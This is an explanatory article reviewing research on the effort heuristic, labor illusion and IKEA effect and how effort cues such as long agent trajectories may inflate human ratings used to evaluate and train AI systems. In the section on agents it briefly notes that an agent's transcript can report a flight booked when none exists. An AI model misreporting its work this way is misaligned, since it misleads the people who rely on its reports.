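# Effort heuristic and labor illusion in human judgments of AI-produced work

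## What are the effort heuristic, the labor illusion and the IKEA effect?

The effort heuristic, the labor illusion and the IKEA effect are tendencies to value a thing for the labor that went into it, or seems to have gone into it, in addition to its own qualities. The labor may be an artist's, a company's or the person's own. Psychologists and marketing researchers described these tendencies in studies using poems, flight searches and flat-pack boxes. The tendencies now matter for artificial intelligence because developers rely on people's judgments to compare and train their systems.

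A website might let people log in with the password field left empty. Its owner asks two AI agents, systems that carry out a task over many steps by using tools such as a file editor, to fix this. One agent makes a single edit and reports that the fault is gone. The other takes forty visible steps, in which it opens many files, searches the code, runs tests, makes its edit, runs the tests again and hands over a two-page report. Both agents make the same correct edit. A rater, meaning a person who scores or compares AI outputs, then marks each fix out of seven.

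If raters are marking only the fix, both agents should get the same mark. But one rater may give the forty-step fix a higher mark because it looks thorough, while another might give it a lower mark because the agent took so long over one line. The wording of the form also matters. If raters were asked which agent was more pleasant to work with, a clear report would be a good reason to prefer one. The problem arises when people are supposed to judge the work but let the effort affect the score.

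### Who does the work, and what the judge sees of it

The effort heuristic is the habit of judging a thing's quality or worth by how much effort we believe went into it. A heuristic is a rule of thumb used when working out the real answer would be slow or impossible. Someone else does the work, and the judge usually learns about the effort only from a statement, such as how many hours a poet spent on a poem. Kruger, Wirtz, Van Boven and Altermatt proposed the idea in 2004 after experiments with poems, paintings and other items. FORRT's *The effort heuristic*, an entry in a catalogue of replications, lists the outcome of one later replication as mixed.

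The labor illusion is the tendency of customers to value a service more when they are shown its work, even though the result is the same. Buell and Norton (2011) named the effect in *The Labor Illusion*. Their main example is a travel website, which can show waiting customers either a plain progress bar or a running list of the airlines it is searching. The running list is an instance of operational transparency, which means showing customers the work a service is doing for them.

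The word "illusion" can mislead, since the display of effort may be entirely truthful. Buell and Norton claim that the appearance of effort is enough to raise the value people see in a service, whether or not the effort benefited them. They also worried that an automated service may do the job faster and still seem worth less, because customers can watch a bank clerk count out notes but can't see a cash machine working. The labor illusion is the closest of the three effects to AI because it was about software from the start.

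In the IKEA effect, people judge their own work. Norton, Mochon and Ariely (2012), in *The IKEA Effect*, define it as the extra value people place on products they have made themselves, compared with objectively similar products they did not make. The effect is named after the Swedish furniture company, whose products arrive unassembled. Norton and colleagues claim that labor alone can be enough to add value, even when the product is a dull standard box that isn't tailored to the maker's taste or fun to build. They add that the labor must succeed, so a kit that somebody abandons halfway should not gain this extra value.

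Experiments tend to separate a statement about effort, a display of work and the experience of working, but an AI agent can supply all three at once. A user might watch the agent's steps, correct its plan along the way, and then read that the task took twelve minutes. If the user then values the result highly, it is hard to know which effect is responsible.

### Four routes to a higher rating

An effort cue is anything that suggests work, such as time taken, visible steps, length or the number of sources. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on training models from human judgments, Lambert says that users can think a model is less intelligent when it replies too fast, even though they want answers sooner. He offers this as an observation and adds that the influence of such interface details is not well studied.

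A cue like that can affect a rating in at least four ways, which are easy to confuse because they can all raise it by the same amount.

One is inference, in which a rater who cannot easily tell how good the work is, but has some idea of how much effort it took, judges the quality by the effort. In *Creativity and aesthetic evaluation of AI-generated artworks*, a review that draws on the psychology of art, Bianchi, Branchini and colleagues (2025) point out that this is usually sensible. All else being equal, a book that took long to write and revise is usually better for it. The reasoning fails in some cases, such as when a good idea arrives in a minute. Buell and Norton describe a version based on time alone, in which customers who find the outcome of a service hard to evaluate may judge it by how long the service lasted. This makes some sense for medical or legal advice, where more time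 with the professional often does mean better service.

The inference from effort to quality depends on a belief about what good work requires. Cho and Schwarz (2008), in *Of great art and untalented artists*, contrast the theory that good art takes effort with the theory that it takes talent. A judge who holds the talent theory has no particular reason to be impressed by long hours, and could even count them against the artist. Similarly, an engineer who thinks that good programmers spot a fault at once might see forty debugging steps as floundering.

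Only inference is the effort heuristic proper, because it is the only case in which people treat effort as evidence of quality. With gratitude, according to Buell and Norton's explanation of the labor illusion, the display makes customers perceive more effort, which makes them want to reciprocate and so value the service more. They need not think the flights are any better. Buell and Norton build on earlier work by Morales, who argued that people can feel they should repay a firm's effort even when it doesn't affect the quality of what they get. Buell, Kim and Tsay (2015), in *Creating Reciprocal Value Through Operational Transparency*, give much the same account of customers who can see employees at work. It is less obvious that anyone feels grateful to a program, but Buell and Norton's questionnaire asked how grateful people felt toward the company, and AI products have companies behind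 them too.

The IKEA effect works through ownership. Norton and colleagues connect it with effort justification, an idea that goes back to the psychologist Leon Festinger in the 1950s: the more effort people put into a pursuit, the more they come to value it. They also connect it with a need to feel competent, which people can meet by shaping and controlling their possessions. Inzlicht, Shenhav and Olivola (2018) note that people readily work harder for better outcomes, yet sometimes find the same outcome more rewarding because they worked harder for it. In the login case, ownership could affect only a rater who had helped, say by telling the agent where to look, and not a colleague who came in at the end.

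The explanation based on reading has the least to do with effort. A long, well-organised report may be easier to take in than a bare edit, or more absorbing, and the rater may give the fix credit for the report. Psychologists call the ease with which people process something fluency. Bianchi and colleagues describe a model of how people come to like art in which ease brings immediate pleasure, while interest comes later, from working at a picture and feeling that one has understood it. Applying this model to software reports is a guess. If it is right, a report that an AI wrote in one second should do as well as one that took it an hour, as long as they read the same.

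The routes are worth separating because they respond to different treatment, and nobody can tell from a higher rating alone which one caused it. If the rater can run the tests and see both fixes pass, they have little need to infer quality from effort, but gratitude and pride might still affect the rating. Using a rater who took no part in the work removes ownership. Rewriting both reports to one template removes most of the difference in reading.

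### Inflation and the fixed-output test

Inflation is a rise in a rating that an effort cue causes while the quality of the work stays the same. To test for it, an experimenter varies the cue, holds the work fixed and compares the ratings. Buell and Norton used flight searches partly because they suit this test well. If two travel sites return the same itineraries at the same price, any difference in how people value the sites must come from something other than the results or the price. For the login fault, an experimenter would take one fix, randomly assign half the raters to see the single edit and half to see the forty steps, and ask them all to rate the fix.

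Researchers cannot always keep the work identical, because people who try harder may make different things, but independent judges can help. In *Work More, Then Feel More*, a paper on effort and feelings, people wrote advertising slogans with more or less effort and rated their own. Outsiders then rated the same slogans, so that the researchers could tell whether more effort had led to better slogans or had made the writers fonder of them.

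A plain correlation does not pass the test. Suppose somebody collects a thousand ratings of AI agents and finds that longer runs score higher. The longer runs may have earned it, since an agent that tests its work twice can catch mistakes that a hastier one leaves in. Or stronger models may happen to write more. A little algebra makes the problem exact. Let each rating equal the quality of the work, plus *b* times the effort cue, plus noise unrelated to either, so that *b* is the inflation per unit of the cue. Somebody who draws the best straight line through ratings against the cue will not, on average, find a slope of *b*. They will find

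*b* + Cov(quality, cue) / Var(cue)

The extra term, a covariance divided by a variance, is the amount by which quality tends to change when the cue goes up by one unit. Even if *b* is zero, the slope is positive whenever more effort goes with better work, which Bianchi and colleagues take to be the normal situation. But hard faults take more steps and may also end in worse fixes. In that case the extra term is negative and can cancel out real inflation, so a flat slope doesn't prove that raters ignore effort. Adjusting for quality helps only to the extent that quality has been measured, and raters are less needed where it is easy to measure.

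In a fixed-output test, some effort cues are also evidence of quality. The forty steps include test runs, so a rater who watches them learns that the fix passes its tests, while a rater who sees only the single edit has to take that on trust. The first rater can reasonably give a higher score. The difference still counts as inflation because the fix is no better, but the term describes the score and doesn't imply that the rater was foolish. Experimenters who want to separate the effect of effort from such evidence can use a cue that carries no information, such as an artificial delay, or let every rater see the tests pass.

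Buell and Norton's measure of perceived value averages answers to four questions: whether the service is of high quality, whether the person would want to use it, what they would pay and whether others would approve. A grateful customer could give higher answers to most of these without thinking the quality was any better, so a rise in perceived value does not necessarily show that people rated quality higher.

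### Agents, and the people who rate them

The distinction between the work and the effort cue resembles one that developers use when testing AI agents. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from Claude's developer Anthropic and the source of the empty-password example, distinguishes the outcome of a task from its transcript. The outcome is the state of things after the agent finishes, such as whether a flight reservation exists in the database. The transcript, or trajectory, is the full record of the agent's steps, and it may well end with a message that the flight was booked even if the database contains no reservation.

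A trajectory contains tool calls, which are individual uses of outside tools, such as a search, a file edit or a test run. It often also contains a reasoning trace, the text a model writes while working towards an answer, which users may see in full or as a summary. A trajectory can therefore contain many effort cues even when the model fails the task.

People don't need to judge an outcome that a program can check. On SWE-bench Verified, a well-known set of coding tasks that Anthropic cites, a fix passes only if it repairs the failing tests without breaking any others. Advice, prose and research reports can't be checked so simply, and even code has qualities that tests don't cover, so developers often ask people to judge these. Some raters are paid. Others are users who click on the answer they prefer, as on the public site Arena, where they choose between two answers without knowing which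 models wrote them.

Developers can also train on such choices. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, describes the method as replacing hand-written reward functions with learned preference models. In outline, raters see two outputs for the same request and pick one. Developers then fit a reward model, a separate model that gives any output a score, so that its scores predict the raters' picks. Finally they train the AI model itself to produce outputs that score well. The standard formula for the fitting step, which the statisticians Bradley and Terry published in 1952, gives the chance that a rater prefers output A to output B as

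1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

Equal scores mean an even chance, and the wider the gap, the surer the pick.

According to Lambert's *Lecture 8*, from the course that accompanies his textbook, that score reflects helpfulness, honesty and tone, but also format, length, the rater's psychology and the interface the rater used. All of these can affect the score because raters only have to pick the better output, and Lambert notes that the outputs may all be correct or all be wrong. Some forms let raters declare a tie, but others do not, including the eight-point scale that Anthropic used in its early work. A rater who sees two identical, correct fixes and cannot declare a tie has to choose based on something other than the fix. If 60 out of every 100 raters in that position chose the forty-step version, the formula would put its score about 0.4 above that of the single edit.

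## Do people rate work higher when told it took more effort?

In each of three experiments published in 2004, Kruger and colleagues kept the object the same and changed how many hours they told people it had taken to make.

The first object was a poem. Some readers heard that the poet had spent 4 hours on it, and others heard 18 hours. They all rated how much they liked the poem and how good it was, and estimated what a poetry magazine would pay for it. Readers who heard 18 hours gave the poem a higher combined score for liking and quality, and estimated a higher price.

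In the second experiment, people judged two paintings by Deborah Kleven, *12 Lines* and *Big Abstract*. Half were told that *12 Lines* took 4 hours and *Big Abstract* took 26, and the rest were told the reverse. They rated each painting separately and then compared the two directly. People preferred *12 Lines* when they thought it had taken longer, and tended to prefer *Big Abstract* when told the reverse. Their estimates of the paintings' value followed much the same pattern. The stated hours seemed to sway self-described art experts as much as other participants. This counts somewhat against the idea that people rely on effort because they lack the expertise to judge quality, although the self-described experts may have lacked it too.

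The third experiment used pictures of medieval arms and armor. For the last piece, Kruger and colleagues said that the blacksmith had worked for either 15 or 110 hours. Half the participants saw a sharp image of it and half saw a low-resolution one. People rated the piece higher when they thought it had taken longer, and the stated hours affected ratings more among those who saw the low-resolution image. The poem and painting experiments showed only that stated hours can matter, but this result helps explain why, since it suggests that people rely more on effort when they find it harder to judge a work by looking at it.

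### How the finding has held up

Ziano and colleagues repeated the poem and painting experiments in 2023. According to FORRT, they replicated the painting result but not the poem result with participants from MTurk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs. They then revised the poem experiment and ran it on Prolific, another recruitment site, with mixed results.

The painting result has the best support of the three, and the poem result is in doubt. FORRT lists no replication of the armor experiment, so the evidence about objects that are hard to judge is limited given how important it is to the theory.

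One possible reason the effect is stronger for paintings than for poems is that people who see two paintings can compare how long each took. 26 hours is clearly a lot next to 4, but someone who reads a single poem and learns that it took 4 hours may not know whether that is long or short for a poem. If this guess is right, effort should matter most when people compare two pieces of work side by side.

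Evidence also comes from outside this line of work. In *The input bias*, Chinander and Schweitzer (2003) studied how people judge a result by what went into it, including money as well as time. They showed 83 students two recorded talks, one about electronic ink and one about optical switches. Before each talk, they told the students how long the speaker had prepared, giving 37 minutes for one talk and 8 hours and 34 minutes for the other. They swapped the figures for about half the students.

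The students then rated each talk from 1 to 10 on five qualities. The talk on electronic ink averaged 7.11 when they believed it had taken a long time to prepare and 5.86 when they believed it had taken a short time. For the talk on optical switches, the averages were 7.38 and 6.62. The gap for electronic ink is about 0.7 standard deviations, a large effect for one line of background information.

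Some of this gap may be fair. One of the five qualities was the speaker's knowledge of the subject, and someone who has prepared for a whole working day probably does know more. But when Chinander and Schweitzer asked the students afterwards, 77% said preparation should not influence their ratings. Those 77% still gave the electronic ink talk 7.23 with the long preparation and 5.77 with the short one. The gap in their ratings of the other talk was smaller and could have been due to chance.

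Chinander and Schweitzer also tested whether the effect arises because students watch differently when they expect a good or bad talk. They showed the electronic ink talk to 63 new students and mentioned the preparation time only afterward. Ratings still averaged 7.65 for the long preparation and 6.21 for the short one, so the effect can't come entirely from what people notice while watching. Each student saw one talk and heard one figure, so people don't always need two figures to compare. However, the long preparation time was about 14 times the short one, a much larger gap than between the poet's 18 hours and 4 hours, which differ by a factor of only 4.5.

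Chinander and Schweitzer think that people automatically associate large inputs with good results because the two often go together in ordinary life. They offered 60 people two kinds of fudge and said that an expensive machine had made one and a cheap machine the other. Tasters compared them on a scale from 1 (fudge A is much better) to 7 (fudge B is much better). On average, they favored the fudge they were told came from the expensive machine, with a mean rating of 3.43 when that was A and 5.00 when it was B, even though 83% said that the cost of the machinery should not matter. An expensive machine is not the same as effort. But the researchers chose fudge because people can judge it by tasting it, so the bias does not seem to be limited to things that are hard to judge, such as abstract paintings.

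The effect seems to have a limit. In a last experiment, 160 people compared a lemon tea with a raspberry tea, again with a story about machines. Half got sweetened teas, and the others got teas that the researchers had spoiled with salt and lime juice. Among people with the sweetened teas, hearing about the expensive machine moved the average from 3.48 to 4.60 in favor of the raspberry. Among those with the spoiled teas, it made no reliable difference. Chinander and Schweitzer suggest that a nasty experience makes people think more carefully. A simpler explanation may be that the spoiled teas were about equally bad, since tasters in a small pilot had given them about 1.5 out of 7.

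### When effort counts for nothing, or against the maker

Cho and Schwarz showed that people stop inferring quality from effort more readily than they would if they simply liked effort. Most people can probably see the sense in both the theory that good art takes effort and the theory that it takes talent, so their judgment depends on which one they have in mind at the time.

In one experiment, Cho and Schwarz directly presented participants with either the effort theory or the talent theory. In the other, they only changed the order of the questions, so that some people judged the quality of the work first and others judged the artist's talent first. In both experiments, people took high effort as a sign of high quality when they had the effort theory in mind, but not when they had the talent theory in mind. Cho and Schwarz conclude that people can form a rule of thumb on the spot from whatever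 belief the task brings to mind.

This makes the effort heuristic rather fragile as a general law. It also means that a questionnaire's design can produce or remove the effect, which might partly explain why the poem result has been so inconsistent. Anyone who asks people to rate both a maker's skill and the work's quality on the same form should probably consider which question comes first.

Learning that a work took more effort can even lower people's ratings of it. In *The effort heuristic in little-c evaluations*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) asked undergraduates to rate the creativity of 20 drawings from an earlier test of everyday creativity, which psychologists call "little-c" to distinguish it from professional creativity. Across three experiments, the students gave lower ratings when given information that the drawings took a lot of effort. Zhang and colleagues suggest that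 information about effort calls up different beliefs depending on the kind of work. Long hours may look like dedication in a professional's painting but like a struggle to come up with an idea in an amateur's sketch.

The questions also differed. Zhang and colleagues asked about creativity, while Kruger and colleagues asked about liking, quality and price. A person could think a labored drawing is well made but not very creative. So the two results don't contradict each other, but they do show that more stated effort doesn't always lead to a higher score.

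### When the judge is the one making the effort

Sometimes the effort people feel is their own, as when they struggle to read a badly printed page. People usually like a thing more when it is easy to read. In *The "Instrumentality" Heuristic* (2009), Labroo and Kim ran three experiments to look for an exception. They argue that people who want to reach a goal put their effort into whatever seems most likely to achieve it. People therefore associate effort with usefulness, and can come to infer that something is useful because it feels like hard work.

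Labroo and Kim had 74 students unscramble sentences about pleasure, self-control or nothing in particular, then showed each student either a clear advert for a box of chocolates or a blurry one that was hard to read. Students who had read about pleasure liked the chocolate more when the advert was blurry, by 5.81 to 3.91 on a seven-point scale, and offered $8.46 for the box instead of $5.00. The pattern reversed for students who had read about self-control, and they offered $3.49 with the blurry advert and $6.19 with the clear one.

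The second experiment used real money. After a similar warm-up, 62 students read about a charity that publicizes dangerous children's products and could put a donation in an envelope. Those with kindness in mind gave an average of 70 cents when the page was hard to read and 30 cents when it was easy. The others gave more when the page was easy to read.

In the third, Labroo and Kim warned some students that the font might make the chocolate advert hard to read. Among students who cared a lot about feeling good, the blurry advert raised the average rating from 4.33 to 5.20 without the warning, but the average was only 4.04 with it. Warned students could attribute the difficulty to the font instead of the chocolate. This is the most useful result of the three because it shows that people can discount an effort cue if they know where it comes from.

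However, each group had only about 12 to 16 students, so the exact sizes of these effects aren't very reliable. This is also a different phenomenon from the effort heuristic, because the students learned nothing about how hard the chocolate maker had worked. If both effects are real, they could push in opposite directions, because a clear account of someone's hard work would show the maker's effort but take little effort to read.

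### Who gets paid for the work

People also use effort to decide what somebody deserves. Burgmer, Forstmann and Stavrova (2018), in *Ideas are cheap*, ran seven studies with 1,463 adults. Most of the studies used a story in which Sally has an idea for a picture and tells Anna how to make it, Anna makes it, and they fight over who gets to take it home. The participants decided who should have it.

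Of the 142 adults who answered this question, 72% chose Anna. Another group divided $1,700 that a friend had offered for the picture and gave Anna an average of $1,049. Earlier research by Li, Shaw and Olson found that six-year-olds side with the person who had the idea, so this judgment seems to change between childhood and adulthood.

Burgmer and colleagues tried several ways to eliminate the preference. When they asked people to imagine that a friend had carried out their idea, people still gave the friend $952 of the $1,700. They also gave the story to a group of German judges, thinking that judges might care about intellectual property. Of the 22 who answered the question about ownership, 18 gave the picture to the person who made it, although the judges split the money almost evenly. The preference also appeared for books, start-ups and cooking, but its size varied a good deal. People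 gave 73% of the profit to someone who painted another person's idea and only 51% to someone who wrote a film script from another person's story.

Perceived effort predicted these splits better than perceived importance or responsibility. To test whether effort was a cause, Burgmer and colleagues gave 366 students a story about two artists, using the 4 and 26 hours from the 2004 painting experiment. When the artist who painted the picture had worked for 26 hours and the artist who had the idea had worked for 4, about 70% of the students said the painter should keep it. That figure was the same when the story mentioned no hours, which suggests that people assume the painting was the hard part. When the researchers swapped the hours, that figure dropped to 54%, and the students no longer had a clear preference.

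But the students did not switch to favoring the person with the idea either. They accepted that this person had now put in more effort, yet only 46% wanted that person to have the painting. So effort explains only part of the preference for the person who did the painting.

These studies measure credit, which is not quite the same as quality. Someone can think that Anna should get more money because she did more work, and also that the picture would be just as good if she had done it in ten minutes. The same doubt applies to price as a measure of the effort heuristic, since a person who names a higher price for an 18-hour poem may just think the poet should be paid for the time. That reason may not apply to AI, because a machine has no evident claim to be paid for its hours.

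### When it makes sense to judge by effort

Bianchi and colleagues think it is usually sensible to judge work by effort. Chinander and Schweitzer are stricter, and say that inputs are a fair stand-in for results when the relationship between the two is direct, consistent and unbiased. They point out several ways this relationship can fail. More input sometimes makes the result worse, as when a long hospital stay increases the risk of infection. Some people get the same result in less time. And people who know they are being judged by their inputs can inflate them, for example by staying late at the office.

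A small calculation shows how much an effort cue should matter. Suppose a rater has to score a research report. Report quality averages 0 with a variance of 1, so a report of quality 2 is excellent, two standard deviations above average. The rater skims the report and it seems average, a 0, but skimming is unreliable, with an error variance of 4. The rater then learns that the report took about as much effort as a typical report of quality 2. The rater believes effort is a good guide to quality, with an error variance of only 1.

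If the errors are independent and follow the usual bell curve, Bayes' rule says to average the three numbers and give each one a weight of 1 divided by its variance. The average quality of reports gets a weight of 1, the quick look gets 1/4 and the effort cue gets 1:

(1 × 0 + 1/4 × 0 + 1 × 2) / (1 + 1/4 + 1) = 2 / 2.25 = 0.89

Without the effort cue the estimate would have been 0, so the cue raised the estimate for an average-looking report by almost one standard deviation. Suppose the rater instead reads the report carefully and checks its claims, which lowers the error variance of the inspection to 0.25 and so raises its weight to 4. If the report still seems average, the estimate is 2 / (1 + 4 + 1), or 0.33.

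Both estimates are correct if effort tracks quality as well as the rater thinks, but inflated if the effort cue carries no information, perhaps because somebody made up the hours. The rater reasons the same way in either case. This is also why the inflation is larger when the work is harder to check.

We can use the same assumptions to calculate how much accuracy a rater would lose by ignoring effort. The last two columns below give the average squared error of the rater's estimates when the effort cue is as reliable as the rater believes.

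| How the rater inspects the report | Inflation from an empty cue of +2 | Error when ignoring a reliable cue | Error when using a reliable cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Quick look | 0.89 | 0.80 | 0.44 |
| Careful check | 0.33 | 0.20 | 0.17 |

An effort cue helps a rater most when they can't inspect the work, but that is also when a misleading cue does the most harm. Before relying on effort to judge quality, a rater therefore needs some reason to think that the two go together for this kind of work and that nobody has faked the effort. A rater who has checked the work carefully can ignore the cue with little loss.

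In practice, an effort cue will often be only partly reliable. Suppose the cue has an error variance of 4, but the rater treats it as 1. After a quick look, the right estimate would be 0.5 / 1.5, or 0.33, so the rater's estimate of 0.89 is more than half a standard deviation too high. Raters probably make this kind of mistake more often than they are fooled completely, since most effort is at least somewhat related to quality.

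The calculation fits some of the experiments well. People who saw a low-resolution picture of armor, which is like a quick look, relied more on the blacksmith's hours. Cho and Schwarz's two theories correspond to different beliefs about how reliable effort is as a cue. A rater who thinks that good reports depend on talent might give effort an error variance of 9 instead of 1, which lowers the estimate after a quick look from 0.89 to 0.16. For the drawings that Zhang and colleagues used, effort would have to count as evidence of low creativity, and the estimate would fall below 0.

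The idea that people use preparation time as evidence, as Bayes' rule recommends, fits less well with what they say about their own judgments. Someone reasoning this way should be willing to defend it, but most people in Chinander and Schweitzer's experiments said that preparation time should not count, and it affected their ratings anyway. That looks more like a habit than a calculation, and a habit could persist even where effort no longer indicates quality. Chinander and Schweitzer doubt that telling people about the bias would correct it, and they suspect that asking people to justify their ratings could make it worse, because hours are easy to cite. For important decisions, they recommend that people judge the result without knowing what went into it.

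A seller can easily make a product seem to have taken longer to make than it did. Chinander and Schweitzer mention a Japanese firm, the National Bicycle Industrial Company, which delivered its custom bicycles three weeks after the order, although making one took less than three hours. They suspect that the wait helped customers feel they were getting something special, but they did not test this.

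## Why do people value a service more when they can watch it work?

Buell and Norton tested the effect of waiting using simulated travel and dating websites that took up to a minute to return results. Waiting tended to lower how much people valued a service, while showing them the work during the wait usually raised it. The experiments do not support the claim that people like slow services.

### Waiting, watching and the amount of work

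In the first of the five experiments, 266 people searched for the same trip on a rebranded copy of a popular travel site. Some got their results immediately, and the others waited 10, 20, 30, 40, 50 or 60 seconds. Of those who waited, some saw only a progress bar, while others also saw a changing list of the sites being searched and an animation of the fares being "found". Everyone got the same flights at the same prices.

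People who saw the display rated the service's value at 5.36 on average on a seven-point scale, compared with 4.96 for people who saw only the bar. The gap is a little under half a standard deviation. Average ratings were higher with the display at all six wait times.

People tended to value the service less as the wait grew, whether or not they could see the search. Buell and Norton adjusted the speed of the animation so that someone who waited a minute saw the same number of sites and fares as someone who waited ten seconds. The experiment therefore can't show whether more visible work would have made up for a longer wait.

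Buell and Norton varied the amount of work in their fourth experiment, in which 116 people all waited 30 seconds for a search of either 3 sites or 36. Showing the work again raised perceived value, from 4.46 to 4.89. The number of sites made no reliable difference, and they conclude that the amount of work actually done does not play a significant role in the effect.

That conclusion is less certain than the one about the display. The display raised value by 0.69 with 36 sites but by only 0.21 with 3 sites, and the smaller gain could easily be chance. The display may well work better when there is more work to show, but the difference between the two gains is 0.48, with a margin of error of about 0.8 in either direction because there were so few people. People also misjudged the number of sites. When asked afterwards, the 3-site group guessed about 7 on average and the 36-site group guessed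 about 13, less than a twofold difference when the real one was twelvefold.

In the second experiment, Buell and Norton asked whether people would choose a slow site over a fast one. They had 118 people search for the same flights on two competing sites, one of which answered instantly while the other took 30 or 60 seconds. When the slow site had the display, 62% preferred it at 30 seconds and 63% at 60 seconds. When it had only a progress bar, 42% preferred it at 30 seconds and 23% at 60 seconds.

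The evidence for a gap between the display and the bar is strong, but the evidence that people prefer a visible search to an instant one is weaker. If about half of the 118 people saw the display, a majority of 62% or 63% is just short of the usual threshold for a statistically significant difference from an even split. People had also already sat through both searches when they named their favorite, so picking the slow site didn't make them wait any longer.

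Buell and Norton found that the display helped in all four samples that used the travel site. No other team seems to have published a direct replication.

### From effort to gratitude

Buell and Norton propose that seeing the work displayed makes people perceive more effort, which makes them feel grateful and so value the service more. To test this, they gave each of 143 people one of five versions of the travel search. In two versions, people first saw a brief message saying that the site was preparing to search 100 sites and listing them. The "gratitude" column below averages how positive, grateful and appreciative people felt toward the company.

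| What people saw | Perceived value | Perceived effort | Gratitude | Sites they thought it searched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instant results | 4.76 | 5.07 | 4.90 | 19 |
| List of 100 sites, then instant results | 4.97 | 5.13 | 5.09 | 25 |
| 30 seconds with a progress bar | 3.82 | 4.59 | 3.44 | 21 |
| List of 100 sites, then 30 seconds with a progress bar | 4.49 | 4.75 | 4.43 | 53 |
| 30 seconds with the display | 5.13 | 5.50 | 5.19 | 28 |

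The display scored only slightly higher than instant results, but far higher than the progress bar. Most of its benefit in this experiment came from preventing the loss of value caused by waiting. Waiting alone did not make the site seem to work harder, as people who saw the progress bar rated its effort, if anything, lower than people who got instant results did.

Buell and Norton then ran a path analysis, a series of regressions that estimates how strongly each step in the chain predicts the next. In standardized units, the link from display to effort was 0.23, from effort to gratitude 0.58 and from gratitude to value 0.68. The strength of the whole chain is the product of its links:

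0.23 × 0.58 × 0.68 = 0.09

In the fourth experiment, the three links in the proposed chain were 0.19, 0.80 and 0.52, which multiply to about 0.08. One link outside the chain was also significant, so the chain may not be the full explanation.

These figures fit the explanation, but they can't show that gratitude causes people to value the service more. Buell and Norton controlled only what people saw and measured everything else with one questionnaire, so someone who simply liked the site would probably have given high ratings throughout. Their questions about effort also covered the site's expertise and thoroughness, which are close to quality. The figures might look much the same if people took the display as a sign of a careful search and therefore felt warmer toward the company.

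People may well value the service more partly because they infer its quality from the work they see. Buell and Norton report similar results when they replace their four-question measure of value with the question about quality alone, so the display seems to raise people's opinion of the service's quality as well as their goodwill toward the company.

Hwang, Lee and Legendre (2024), in *Operational Transparency as a Service Design*, later examined whether watching staff at work affects people's opinion of a brand through gratitude and then perceived value. Wang, Esmark Jones and Voorhees (2025), in *Looking behind the curtain*, focus on what customers imagine when they can see behind the scenes. Both studies concern businesses where customers can watch the operation itself, so evidence for gratitude there would not settle how the travel site's display works.

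### When a display makes things worse

The fifth experiment used a dating site called Perfect Match. The 280 participants entered their preferences, and the site reported that it had found 127 possible matches nearby. Some people saw their best match at once, and the rest waited 15 or 30 seconds. The display showed a counter ticking through the 127 people, along with the traits the participant had asked for. Everyone got the same profile, with a compatibility score of 96.4%, but Buell and Norton varied the photo so the match looked attractive, average or unattractive.

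With an attractive photo and a 15-second wait, people rated the service's value at 4.06 on average with the display and 3.05 with the progress bar. Instant results averaged 3.34, but the difference between that and the display's rating could be due to chance. With an unattractive photo the pattern reversed, and the display averaged 2.47 after 15 seconds while the progress bar and instant results both averaged about 3.2. After 30 seconds, the display's average was lower still, at 2.10. With an average photo, the ratings did not differ reliably.

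The effect of showing a service's work depends on how good the result is. Buell and Norton's explanation is that people blame a service when they see it try hard and still do badly. This seems to suggest that customers treat effort as evidence of quality more than they feel grateful for it, since a grateful customer would presumably give some credit for trying. Someone judging quality would instead conclude that a service that searches carefully and still finds a poor match must be bad at its job. In general, this suggests that visible effort is more likely to inflate ratings of decent work than ratings of bad work.

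Too much detail can also put people off. *Progressive Disclosure* (2018) reports on the E-meter, a program that could explain its assessment of a text word by word or only for the document as a whole. Before using the program, participants expected the word-by-word version to be more accurate, but afterward some preferred the other version, either because the detail distracted them or because they thought the less transparent system had more sophisticated abilities. Detailed explanations also made some users wrongly believe that the program was making mistakes. Explaining an answer is different from showing the work as it happens, but people might also be less impressed by a search once they can see how simple it is.

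A truthful display also shows when nobody is working. In *Operational Transparency*, Bray (2023) criticizes earlier studies for assuming that customers will see effort but not idleness. Bray analyzed 4.68 million parcel deliveries by Cainiao, the logistics arm of the Chinese company Alibaba. Customers could see in an app when each parcel was sent, moved and scanned, and they scored the delivery from 1 to 5 afterwards.

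Customers tended to rate deliveries higher when the logged steps came later in the shipping time. Bray gives two extreme examples. One customer gave a 1 to a delivery that passed through three facilities within a day and then sat still for four days. Another gave a 5 to a delivery that made little progress for six days and then moved steadily until it arrived. Among otherwise similar deliveries, those whose average logged step came four-fifths of the way through the shipping time scored about 0.05 points higher than those where it came a fifth of the way through. That is small on a five-point scale where the average is already 4.82, but it is about the same increase as for a delivery that arrived a day sooner.

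Parcels that stall late may also get worse treatment in other ways, so Bray looked for events that change the timing of the work without changing its quality, such as weekends, when carriers do less. Using weekends this way more than doubled the estimated effect, while a similar method based on warehouse delays halved it. The effect also appeared in 7.78 million deliveries that Bray had left out of the original sample, though it was weaker for the fastest shipping option.

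Customers might remember the end of a delivery best, or a quick start might raise their hopes too high. They may also just check the app more often when they expect the parcel. There is no sign that they gave higher scores for a longer log. Deliveries with four logged steps averaged 4.83 and those with ten averaged 4.79, but difficult routes may need more steps, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of log length.

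### Cooks who can see their customers

When people are doing the work, showing it to customers can change the work itself. Buell and colleagues tested this at the grill of a university dining hall, where a wall hid the cooks from the customers. They set up a silent video link between an iPad in the kitchen and another where customers ordered. At different times over two weeks, the customers could see the cooks, the cooks could see the customers, both could see each other, or neither could.

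In the 2014 draft of the paper, 328 customers rated their satisfaction with the food on a seven-point scale. The average was 4.68 when customers and cooks could not see each other. It was 4.87 when only the customers could see, which is not a reliable increase. It rose to 5.15 when only the cooks could see, although the customers did not know the cooks could see them, and to 5.49 when both could see.

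The food or the service had probably improved, because the customers who did not know that the cooks could see them cannot have been responding to a display. An observer in the kitchen timed 589 items and noted how the cooks worked. When cooks and customers could see each other, the cooks attended to orders more conscientiously, overcooked food less often and took 13.2% less time than the standard. The Daily Meal's *Food Tastes Better When The Cook Can See You, Says Harvard Study* quotes Buell as saying that the food "objectively got better".

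The higher ratings were therefore at least partly deserved. The journal version of the paper by Buell and colleagues reports larger gains than the draft, with customers' quality ratings up 22.2% and preparation time down 19.2%. An earlier revision attributes these figures to "fully specified models", so the difference from the draft seems to come from the statistical analysis. Neither version's headline figure measures how much watching the work inflates ratings, because the work itself also changed.

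Only 18.3% of the customers had noticed the iPads, so the condition in which only customers could see the cooks was too weak a test to show that watching them has no effect on customers.

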